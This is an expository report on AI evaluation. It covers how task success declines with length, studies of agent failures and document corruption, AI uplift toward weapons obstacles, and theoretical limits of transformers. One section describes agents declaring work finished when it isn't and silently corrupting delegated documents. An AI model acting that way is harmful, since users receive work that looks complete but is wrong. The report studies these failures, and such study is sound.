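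Tests may not keep up with new models, because developers now release one every few weeks and a large laboratory trial takes months. In a review of the judgement on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the judgement depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May. Predictions don't make up for slow testing very well either, as AISI's mistaken forecast for Zero Energy shows.

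### How many obstacles have to give way?

A defender of the inability argument can reply that all this concerns only one obstacle. Even if a model removes it, making a weapon still takes materials, equipment, practical skill and time to work without attracting attention.

Suppose a project has three independent requirements and a 20% chance of meeting each. Its chance of meeting all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If a model made one requirement certain to be met, that chance would rise fivefold to 4%, but the project would still fail 96% of the time.

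The trial supports this reply. If models multiplied the success rate by 1.4 at each of three independent stages, they would multiply it by about 2.7 over the whole sequence. The same pooled analysis estimated only 1.32 for the core sequence, although both estimates are very uncertain. One likely reason is that people who can do the hardest stage would mostly have managed the easier ones anyway, so help with those adds few completions.

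But the requirements aren't independent for everyone. A well-funded group with trained staff may already meet most of them, and a model that supplies the missing one could make a large difference to that group. The reply is therefore strongest for lone beginners, and the trial is also most informative about them.

A model may also help a little with every requirement. In the example, raising each of the three chances from 20% to 40% would bring the overall chance to 6.4%, more than the 4% from solving one requirement completely. A threshold based only on whether a model can replace scarce experts would cover the increase to 4% but could miss the larger increase to 6.4%.

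## Why does success fall as a task gets longer?

Language models fail more often on long tasks partly because a small risk of error at each step adds up to a large risk over the whole task. This is the best-known explanation, but it is incomplete because agents can repair some mistakes and some steps are much riskier than others.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

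The 50% horizon is the number of steps n at which the chance of completing them all falls to 50%. If p is the chance of success on each step, then pⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln p. The horizon is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. When errors are rare, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete grows quickly. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but makes the tasks a model can complete ten times as long.

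### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that today's language models are "doomed" because they are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time and base each token on the ones before it. He reasons that if each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slides from September 2025, in which he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an earlier post, reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepts that training can reduce e but says that it can't eliminate the problem.

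Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds nothing wrong with the argument's algebra but identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and errors are permanent. LeCun's slides state the independence assumption, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

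The assumption that errors are permanent is hard to defend for single tokens. A model can write a wrong calculation in its chain of thought, correct it two lines later and still give the right answer. The assumption is more plausible for the steps of an agent's task, where a mistake can end up in a file or a database.

### A half-life in human time

Toby Ord (2025) applies the same idea to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, but uses minutes of human working time instead of steps. He suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, or half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would therefore have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

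If the model is right, every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because solving 2^(−t/h) = 0.8 gives t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. Ord checked this against METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model much worse. Its 80% horizon is 27 minutes and its 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. From that 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

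The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is uncertain for any one model. METR corrected its fitting procedure in March 2026. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures from that month for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 20 minutes at 80% and 55 minutes at 50%, which raises the model's ratio to 0.36. If Opus 4.5's ratio rose in the same proportion, it would be about 0.13, still less than half the predicted ratio. Most of the models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also fell below the prediction, with 80% horizons between one-sixth and one-quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

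The choice between the half-life model and METR's curve matters most to someone who needs high reliability. Opus 4.5's 99% horizon, the length of task it is predicted to complete 99% of the time, is about four minutes under the half-life model and seven seconds under METR's curve.

### Equal length, unequal difficulty

Agents fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on long ones than Ord predicted. This may be because their risk of failing drops as they get further into a task. Ord came to believe this in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk to rise or fall over time. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that the fitted risk fell for every model.

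But the same pattern appears if the risk is constant within each task and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. At 27 minutes, it succeeds on 98% of the first group and 54% of the second, or about 81% overall. At 4 hours 49 minutes, it succeeds on 85% of the first group and almost none of the second, or about 51% overall. These overall rates are very close to Opus 4.5's.

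Tasks of similar length can differ widely in how likely a model is to complete them. In METR's tests, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt for about two thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If it had an even chance of success on each of these tasks, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of them.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that an ordinary horizon curve can't separate these two explanations. Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty, each with a constant risk, and a Weibull fit wrongly showed a falling risk. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

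Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the risk of failure is constant over the task. If it is, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour version once. The task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the usual 50% horizon, the length at which a single attempt succeeds half the time. If each task is instead either always or never solved, extra attempts make no difference, so the two lengths should be equal. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the four-attempt length is shorter by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, which falls between the two predictions.

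Zhao's analysis found no model with clear evidence of a falling risk of failure. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the evidence suggested a rising risk, assuming that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The result is weaker on the newer suite, and it disappears there if the analysis uses only tasks that people were timed on.

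A rising risk of failure could mean that agents become more error-prone as they go, or that an eight-hour task is more than twice as hard for a model as a four-hour one. We can't tell which from Zhao's data, because nobody ran the same task at several lengths. Either way, there is little reason to think the risk falls as agents work longer.

### What repair changes

Some mistakes clearly do no lasting harm. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every attempt at the Zero Energy cyber range, and its median attempt used 73 million tokens. Even if the model wrote only 1% of those tokens and read the rest, one fatal error per million written tokens would have made it fail about half the time.

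The formula can also account for repair. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs a share r of those errors before they affect anything else, only 1% × (1 − r) of steps leave lasting damage.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

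Repairing nine out of ten errors raises the success rate as much as making a tenth as many errors. A model can therefore get much better at long tasks without becoming more accurate at single steps. The table does not count the time that repairs take, which matters if the agent's time is limited.

Bad repairs can undo most of this gain. If the model repairs 90% of its errors but also spoils 0.5% of the steps it got right, its horizon drops from 693 steps to 116. Whether checking helps depends heavily on what the agent checks its work against. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reconsidering it without outside information. A failed software test or a rejected password provides such information.

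An agent can also repair an error later in the task. Miranda proposes a model in which an agent is either on track or off track and can move back and forth between the two. If it leaves the track on 1% of steps and has a 10% chance of returning at each step after that, it spends about 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, of a long task on track. Its chance of being on track at the end also levels off at about 91% as the task gets longer. Success falls towards zero only if some errors are permanent. If one step in 2,000 does permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the chance of avoiding such damage halves about every 1,400 steps.

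Agents can fix their mistakes during a run, and METR's measurements include those fixes. The failure rate in Ord's model therefore covers only the mistakes that agents don't fix. It can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes or because it recovers from more of them. METR saw signs of better recovery in its original study, where newer models adapted to mistakes more often than an early GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions.

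### A task with nothing to plan

When a model fails a real task, it is hard to tell whether it made a mistake partway through or never knew what to do. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that rules out the second explanation. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, because each turn supplied the next word and the dictionary contained every number.

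All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, that chance would have fallen to about 50% only at turn 69.

Larger models completed more steps before failing, although the smaller ones could already do a single step. The benefit of size therefore isn't only extra knowledge or better planning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may have redundant internal circuits that cancel out some errors, but they didn't establish this.

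The models in that experiment had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In a second experiment, each model received all the words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words. Models that reasoned first did far better. The last column below shows their results as an error rate, calculated with the simple formula.

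| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

All four models would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps. But over 2,000 steps, the formula predicts a success rate of about 81% for GPT-5 and about 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

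### Self-conditioning

In the turn-by-turn experiment, models also became less accurate on later turns, even though earlier mistakes weren't counted again. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

The model's accuracy may have fallen because the text grew longer, or because the text now included the model's own mistakes. To separate these two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

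Both causes reduced accuracy. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors once its own earlier errors are in its context. A plausible reason is that training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

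Increasing model size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

Training models to reason before answering helped more. Qwen3 models trained this way were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers, and the harness had removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Asking ordinary models to write a chain of thought didn't stop self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, because the checks used up the context window and sometimes contained errors.

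Self-conditioning can't cause a model's first mistake, so it doesn't affect the outcome of a task that a single mistake ruins. When the agent can still recover from a mistake, self-conditioning makes recovery less likely.

It is harder to say how common self-conditioning is in real work. Sinha and colleagues examined records of failed agent runs and found similar behaviour in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find a better approach, and the researchers acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tests is subjective.

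### Newer tests of self-conditioning

Nobody seems to have repeated the inserted-error experiment on the leading models of late 2026, but two related studies add to it.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model running without reasoning, on keeping a ledger for 400 steps. At each step the model had to number the record, add two numbers, and identify whether the record had appeared before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 total steps, and it got about 0.4% of the sums wrong throughout. Errors in spotting repeated records rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some of the later repeats referred to records much further back. So a model's error rate can rise on one part of a task while staying steady on another.

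Serval then added ten to the model's count partway through. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. The false count didn't lead to new counting mistakes, since each number was still one more than the last, but the model never corrected the original error. LeCun's argument assumes this kind of error. When each new message stated the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

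A harness may do better to describe an agent's mistakes truthfully than to remove them from its history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had just entered a wrong value, changed the history, and let a newer model, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, take over. When the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the correct value, the model got 44% of the next few values right, compared with 50% when the history was unchanged. When a note truthfully described the mistake and gave the correct value, the model got 66% right, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length.

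The model saw the correct value with both changes, so seeing it wasn't enough. The false history probably also made it look as if there was nothing left to fix. The two versions differed in other ways, including who seemed to have supplied the value, so the experiment doesn't prove that this was the reason. Still, there is an important difference from the running total, where a mistake exists only in the text and removing it leaves nothing to repair. An agent's mistake may remain in a database, and the agent needs to know it is there.

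### Which parts of the argument hold?

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is valid, and it explains why small differences in accuracy become large differences over a long task. The formula works best for routine work, provided that the error rate counts only mistakes that nobody repairs. LeCun's stronger claim, that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign, has held up badly, because models still write one token at a time and can now complete far longer tasks than when he first made the argument. He is right that any fixed rate of permanent errors would eventually ruin a long enough task, but that is also true of people.

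Success still falls as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which a chain of events must unfold correctly. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short chains. The drop was smallest when the model ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the tools around the model also affect how quickly success falls.

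The assumption that every step is equally risky is much less realistic. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on decisions taken from long tasks and found that they did worst when the right choice depended on work much further ahead. More reasoning hardly helped, changing GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2. Reasoning helped far more with adding up numbers, possibly because the model already had all the information it needed, whereas the evidence that settles these decisions appears only later in the work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer.

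A few risky decisions can produce the same overall success rate as many small risks. Suppose a 100-step task has 97 routine steps, each with a 99.99% chance of success, and three difficult decisions, each with a 72% chance. The model completes the task about 37% of the time, the same as if every step had a 99% chance. Adding 900 routine steps would lower that rate only to about 34%, whereas adding three more difficult decisions would lower it to about 14%.

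## What goes wrong during a long attempt?

A success rate can't show whether an agent failed through many small slips or a few bad decisions. Several studies from 2026 examined what agents actually did, and they mostly point to bad plans and sudden large mistakes, and much less to a steady build-up of small ones.

### A failed run in an online shop

One example comes from HORIZON, a benchmark that Wang, Bai and colleagues released in April 2026. An agent in a simulated online shop had to report the total of a customer's latest cancelled order, and apparently also had a task in the Video Games section. At action 4 it was on the page listing the orders but left for Video Games without reading them. It did the same at action 10. At action 32 it correctly read the total, $365.42, but decided to visit Video Games again before reporting it. It never reported the total, and the run ended at the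 60-action limit.

The researchers based examples like this partly on failure patterns that others had reported, so it is an illustration, not an exact log. It shows how a harmless mistake can end in failure. Leaving the orders page damaged nothing, and the agent still had 28 actions left after it read the total. It failed because it kept repeating a mistake it could have fixed at any time. Self-conditioning may have contributed, since each detour in the record could make another more likely, but one run isn't enough to tell.

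### Making the same tasks longer

HORIZON starts with short tasks and lengthens them. It measures a task's length by the fewest useful actions that would complete it, which researchers can work out for tasks they build themselves. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

The researchers lengthened command-line and database tasks by inserting steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as a permission check before changing a file. For web and robot tasks, they joined several separate tasks into one. These combined tasks are a bit like METR's thousand one-hour problems because several workers could divide them, but a single agent still has to keep track of them all.

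Two models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, made 3,132 attempts at tasks in four areas, and 1,995 of those attempts failed. In every area, success rates dropped sharply once tasks passed a certain length. This happened after very little lengthening for web and robot tasks, and later for command-line and database tasks.

GPT-5-mini succeeded on 92.6% of the shortest tasks with a pair of simulated robot arms, but its success rate fell to 40.7%, 25.9% and then 7.4% as the tasks got longer. These percentages are consistent with 27 attempts at each length, so they are rough. Still, independent errors could hardly explain such a steep fall. If the model had an independent 92.6% chance of completing each short task, it would take about 34 of them in a row to bring the success rate down to 7.4%.

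A more likely reason is that the model had to write its whole plan before the simulation ran any of it. In one example, the plan sends a gripper to pick up a second cube while it is still holding the first. An agent that could see the result of each action might notice the mistake.

### Seven kinds of failure

HORIZON sorts failures into seven categories, and one failed run can belong to several.

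| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent misses a change in a page, file or object, or doesn't notice that a command failed |
| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent overlooks part of it |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order |
| History error accumulation | Later steps build on an early mistake |
| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact |
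| Memory limitation | Information the agent needs has dropped out of its context |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The information is still in the context, but the agent stops acting on it |

Planning errors were the most common failure for both models, making up 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Memory errors accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Claude Sonnet 4 often misread its environment (32.5%) or its instructions (16.5%).

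The types of failure also varied with the kind of work. Planning errors made up 94.9% of failures on the robot-arm tasks, where the model produced only a plan, but 36.7% on the command-line tasks, where an agent can also misread the result of a command.

A language model did most of the labelling. Two experts first labelled the same 40 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's labels agreed with one expert's at 0.84 on 40 runs. This is closer than the agreement between the two experts, but the model's labels could still be wrong. Forty runs are also only 2% of the failures, far too few to test the rarer categories.

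Wang, Bai and colleagues describe memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and history error accumulation as mainly problems of long tasks, and conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate. Both claims are plausible, but they break failures down by area and model, not by length, so it is hard to check how much any category grows as tasks get longer. History error accumulation accounted for only 0.1% of failures on the command line and none elsewhere, possibly because the labels give the cause of the first mistake even when the real damage came from what the agent built on it.

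### Choosing what looks best now

One explanation for planning errors is that models pick whichever action looks best at the moment, without working out where it leads. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in a setting with no hidden information and no randomness.

Their agent answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links connect people, places and things. To find out where a film's director was born, it would move from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. Each question came with a piece of the graph that was guaranteed to contain a route to the answer. The researchers kept the model the same, by default Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and compared three ways of choosing a move:

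- **Single step** takes the move with the highest score.
- **Beam search** keeps several of the highest-scoring partial routes.
- **Lookahead** follows each move further into the graph and scores where it leads.

The accuracy of single-step search fell rapidly as the answer got further away. Beam search helped only a little, while lookahead lost accuracy more slowly. Single-step and beam search often chose a trap as their first move, meaning a move that scores well but leads to a bad part of the graph. They usually left the correct route within a few moves and rarely got back to it.

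The best evidence that early choices caused the failures comes from tests in which the researchers forced the first move. All three methods performed equally well after a correct first move and failed after a trap. Lookahead could recover from many mistakes, but apparently not from these traps.

The researchers also prove that an agent that chooses each move by its immediate score can miss an arbitrarily large reward. Suppose move A scores 0.9 and move B scores 0.8, so the agent always takes A. If A is a dead end and B leads to a reward of 100, the agent gets nothing. Keeping ten routes open doesn't help if ten dead ends score higher than B. Looking ahead to see where each move leads helps if the reward is within the number of steps the agent checks.

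The proof is sound, but it applies to agents that ignore consequences when they score a move. The weakest part of Wang, Wu and colleagues' argument is their claim that ordinary step-by-step reasoning works this way. A model can write in its chain of thought that deleting a backup now would make a later step impossible to undo, and then choose differently. A small model from 2024 is weak evidence of how often the leading models do this. If GPT-6.2 Astra always took whatever looked best at the time, its perfect record on the Zero Energy network would be surprising.

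Newer models probably still have a milder form of the problem, since they struggle with far-reaching decisions in *The Tasteful Agent*. Lookahead, which lets an agent in a knowledge graph inspect a move before making it, is also harder to use elsewhere. An agent working in an office, for example, can't send an email to see what happens and then take it back.

### Damage that stays in the document

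A model can damage the work even while carrying out a good plan. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research benchmark covering documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Each edit comes with a second edit that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original accounts. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares the content of the two versions and ignores harmless differences in wording or layout. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower a recipe's score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

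A full run has 20 edits, or ten such pairs. Each edit starts a new session with the current documents and no record of earlier edits, so an early mistake can affect later edits only through the documents. A growing history of its own mistakes therefore can't explain why the model gets worse.

The scores below are the percentage of the original content that survived, averaged over all fields, for five of the 19 models.

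| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

The best three models, all available by March 2026, lost about a quarter of the content on average. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, a difference that a short test would not have shown. Losses also varied greatly by field. Seventeen of the 19 models kept Python code essentially intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

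Most single runs didn't decline as smoothly as these averages suggest. Laban and colleagues found that pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points accounted for 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's total loss, although only 38% of its runs had such a drop. By a rough calculation, those runs lost about 43 points each on average from these drops, while the other runs lost very little. Someone who delegated this work would usually get back a nearly intact document and sometimes a badly damaged one.

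The average loss also slowed over time. If every pair of edits had done as much damage as the first, Claude Opus 4.6 would have ended at about 55% instead of 73%. The slowdown would make sense if some documents are much easier to damage than others, since the fragile ones would be damaged early and the rest would stay mostly intact.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models mostly kept it but introduced errors. A missing page is easier to spot than a wrong quantity, so the strongest models' errors may be harder to find.

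Irrelevant files in the same folder also did more harm as the number of edits grew. Removing them improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20.

Tools did not prevent this when Laban and colleagues tested four GPT models with a basic harness that could read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with the harness than without it. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with the harness and 71.5% without it, and GPT-4.1 scored 40.4% and 49.5%. With the harness, the models had to read two to five times as much text, and they often rewrote files by hand even though they could have changed single lines.

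For GPT-5.4, though, the whole disadvantage of using tools appeared in the first two edits, where it lost about five points more with tools than without. After that, it lost slightly less with tools. The researchers say their harness wasn't optimised, so a better one might well reverse the result.

The test may understate what models can do, because it gives them no chance to compare their work with an earlier version, as a careful employee would. But the scores may also be too generous, since models carried out only part of the instruction in about one edit in six, and a partial edit is easier to reverse.

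### Finding the first mistake

An agent can't correct a mistake it doesn't notice, and if it blames the wrong step, it may fix a symptom and leave the cause. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models judge the individual steps of an agent's run.

One study collected 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, which involved answering questions, searching the web, using software tools and serving customers. People labelled all 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. A neutral step is a reasonable attempt that achieves little, such as following a valid link to a page that no longer exists. After a mistake, every step that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

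Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps before discussing their differences. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the final human labels on only 67% to 72% of steps. Even these figures may be too high, because the experts could see the three models' labels while they worked. Across the 20 models, the most common problems were a bias towards calling steps correct and difficulty telling a neutral step from a wrong one.

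Both problems make the first mistake harder to find. If a model judged each step correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would accept four correct steps and then catch a mistake at step five only about 17% of the time. The real figure should be higher, because confusing a correct step with a neutral one doesn't stop the model from finding the first mistake. But each extra step before the mistake gives the model another chance to blame the wrong step. Most of these runs had fewer than 16 steps, so the records of much longer attempts could be much harder to check.

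DELEGATE-52 offers similar evidence. It gave GPT-5.4 an original document and an edited version and asked it to rate how closely they matched. On pairs of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the program's scores, and the models acting as judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly.

Fan and colleagues also conclude that runs fail because of many accumulated mistakes rather than a single one, since 48% of the steps in failed customer-service runs were wrong. Their labelling rule weakens this conclusion, because one early mistake can make a dozen later steps count as wrong. Successful runs contained mistakes too, and in customer service 8% of their steps were wrong.

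### Sorting the failures

Most of these failures fit into four groups: bad planning, lost information, faulty execution, and declaring the work finished when it isn't. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and sorted failures into six groups. Three closely match the first three here, and the others concern teams of agents, security, and faults in the tests. The match is only modest support, because the paper is a narrative review that grouped categories from existing papers.

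**Planning** failures are the largest group in HORIZON, and the knowledge-graph experiment shows that one bad early choice can decide the outcome. Some plans also fail because the agent meets each requirement separately but not all of them together. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a travel-planning test in which GPT-4, a much older model, produced an acceptable itinerary 0.6% of the time, although it met individual requirements far more often.

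**Lost information** covers two problems that need different solutions. The information may have dropped out of the context, or it may still be there but the agent no longer uses it. A larger context window wouldn't fix the second problem. The review describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a long history, even though the context still contained everything they needed. They mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

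**Execution** errors include misread results, failed commands that the agent thinks succeeded, and most of the damage in DELEGATE-52. In HORIZON, they made up roughly half of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, if misread instructions count as execution errors, but a much smaller share of GPT-5-mini's.

**Declaring the work finished too early** has no category of its own in HORIZON, so the results don't show what share of failures it accounts for. In one example, an agent had to count a shop's customer reviews, saw "126 records found" on a report about products, gave 126 as the answer and stopped. HORIZON classifies this as a false assumption. In another, a user asked a database agent for several statistics about a county's high schools, and the agent answered only one part, which HORIZON classifies as a planning error. These failures may matter out of proportion to their number, because a wrong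 answer looks like a finished job, whereas a run that hits its action limit has visibly failed.

The boundaries between the groups are not very firm. HORIZON contains a second example with the same cancelled order and detour to Video Games, but attributes them to the agent forgetting the total. The same behaviour can therefore look like an accumulating error or a memory failure. A model that tends to call early steps correct may also place the error at a later step, which would mislabel some planning errors as execution errors.

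Some of HORIZON's published figures are inconsistent. It attributes 27.5% of all failures to memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions, but gives 20.8% for one model and 6.6% for the other, and no average of those two can reach 27.5%. It is safe to say that planning errors are common and that different models fail in different ways, but the exact percentages deserve little weight, especially for newer models.

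The sudden losses in DELEGATE-52 are better established, because programs measured nearly all of them and no model had to decide what counted as a failure. The knowledge-graph experiment is stronger evidence about causes than any labels, because the researchers changed the suspected move and ran the task again. Doing the same with long software or office tasks would be expensive, but it would show whether the step a judge blames caused the failure.

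## Are some long tasks impossible for a language model in principle?

A better model might avoid the failures described so far, but some researchers claim that certain tasks are impossible for any language model because of the way it computes. Whether they are right depends on whether the model has to answer immediately, can write out its reasoning first, or can run as an agent with tools and files. A task that is provably impossible for a model that answers immediately can be easy for one that takes notes or runs a program.

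### Five cups and a ball

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network with a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once and passes its results to the next. A longer prompt therefore lets the model do more work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence.

Suppose a ball is under cup 2 in a row of five, and someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, then 4 and 1. A person would follow the ball to cup 5, then cup 4, then cup 1. A model that has to answer immediately could instead combine the swaps in pairs in one layer, combine the pairs into fours in the next, and so on, so ten layers are enough for about a thousand swaps. But this method needs another layer each time the list doubles, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

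Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe earlier proofs of this limit. Even with ideal training, a transformer that answers immediately can't keep track of some systems like the cups once the input is long enough. The proofs assume that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ roughly contains the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, while NC¹ includes problems that seem to need more layers as the input grows. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

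The theorem doesn't give the length at which a real model will fail. With the pairing shortcut, 40 layers could in principle handle about a trillion swaps. A model that loses track of the ball after 50 swaps has failed for some reason other than a lack of layers, perhaps because it never learned the shortcut. Nobody knows such a shortcut for some other problems, such as working out whether a long list of if-then rules leads to a contradiction.

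### What written reasoning changes

The model can instead write down the ball's position after each swap: 5, 5, 4, 1. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, and the next token gets a new pass through all the layers. The next position depends only on the last position and the next swap, so finding it is as easy on the four-thousandth swap as on the fourth.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds, depending on how fast the number of written steps grows with the input length, n.

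| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Cannot track every system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About log n | Slightly more, but probably cannot tell whether one-way links connect two points in a network |
| Proportional to n | Can track any system with a fixed number of states |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

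The last row covers most of what people use computers for. A transformer with no limit on the number of written steps can even imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that in the proofs, the written tokens typically record the machine's state and memory contents.

Real models seem to use their reasoning in a similar way. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) examined how Gemini 3.0 Pro rearranges stacks of blocks. Summaries of its reasoning suggest that the model uses the written tokens as working memory while it works down through a tower to the block it needs.

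So for a very large class of problems, a model that writes out its reasoning could succeed in principle. But the theorems show only that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training will find them or that the model will carry out thousands of steps without a mistake. Some also assume a slightly idealised transformer.

A task can also take too many steps to be practical, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. A method that takes n² steps would need 100 million tokens for an input of 10,000 tokens. AISI allows the same number for a whole attempt at The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack.

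### How much can GPT-6 Astra do without writing?

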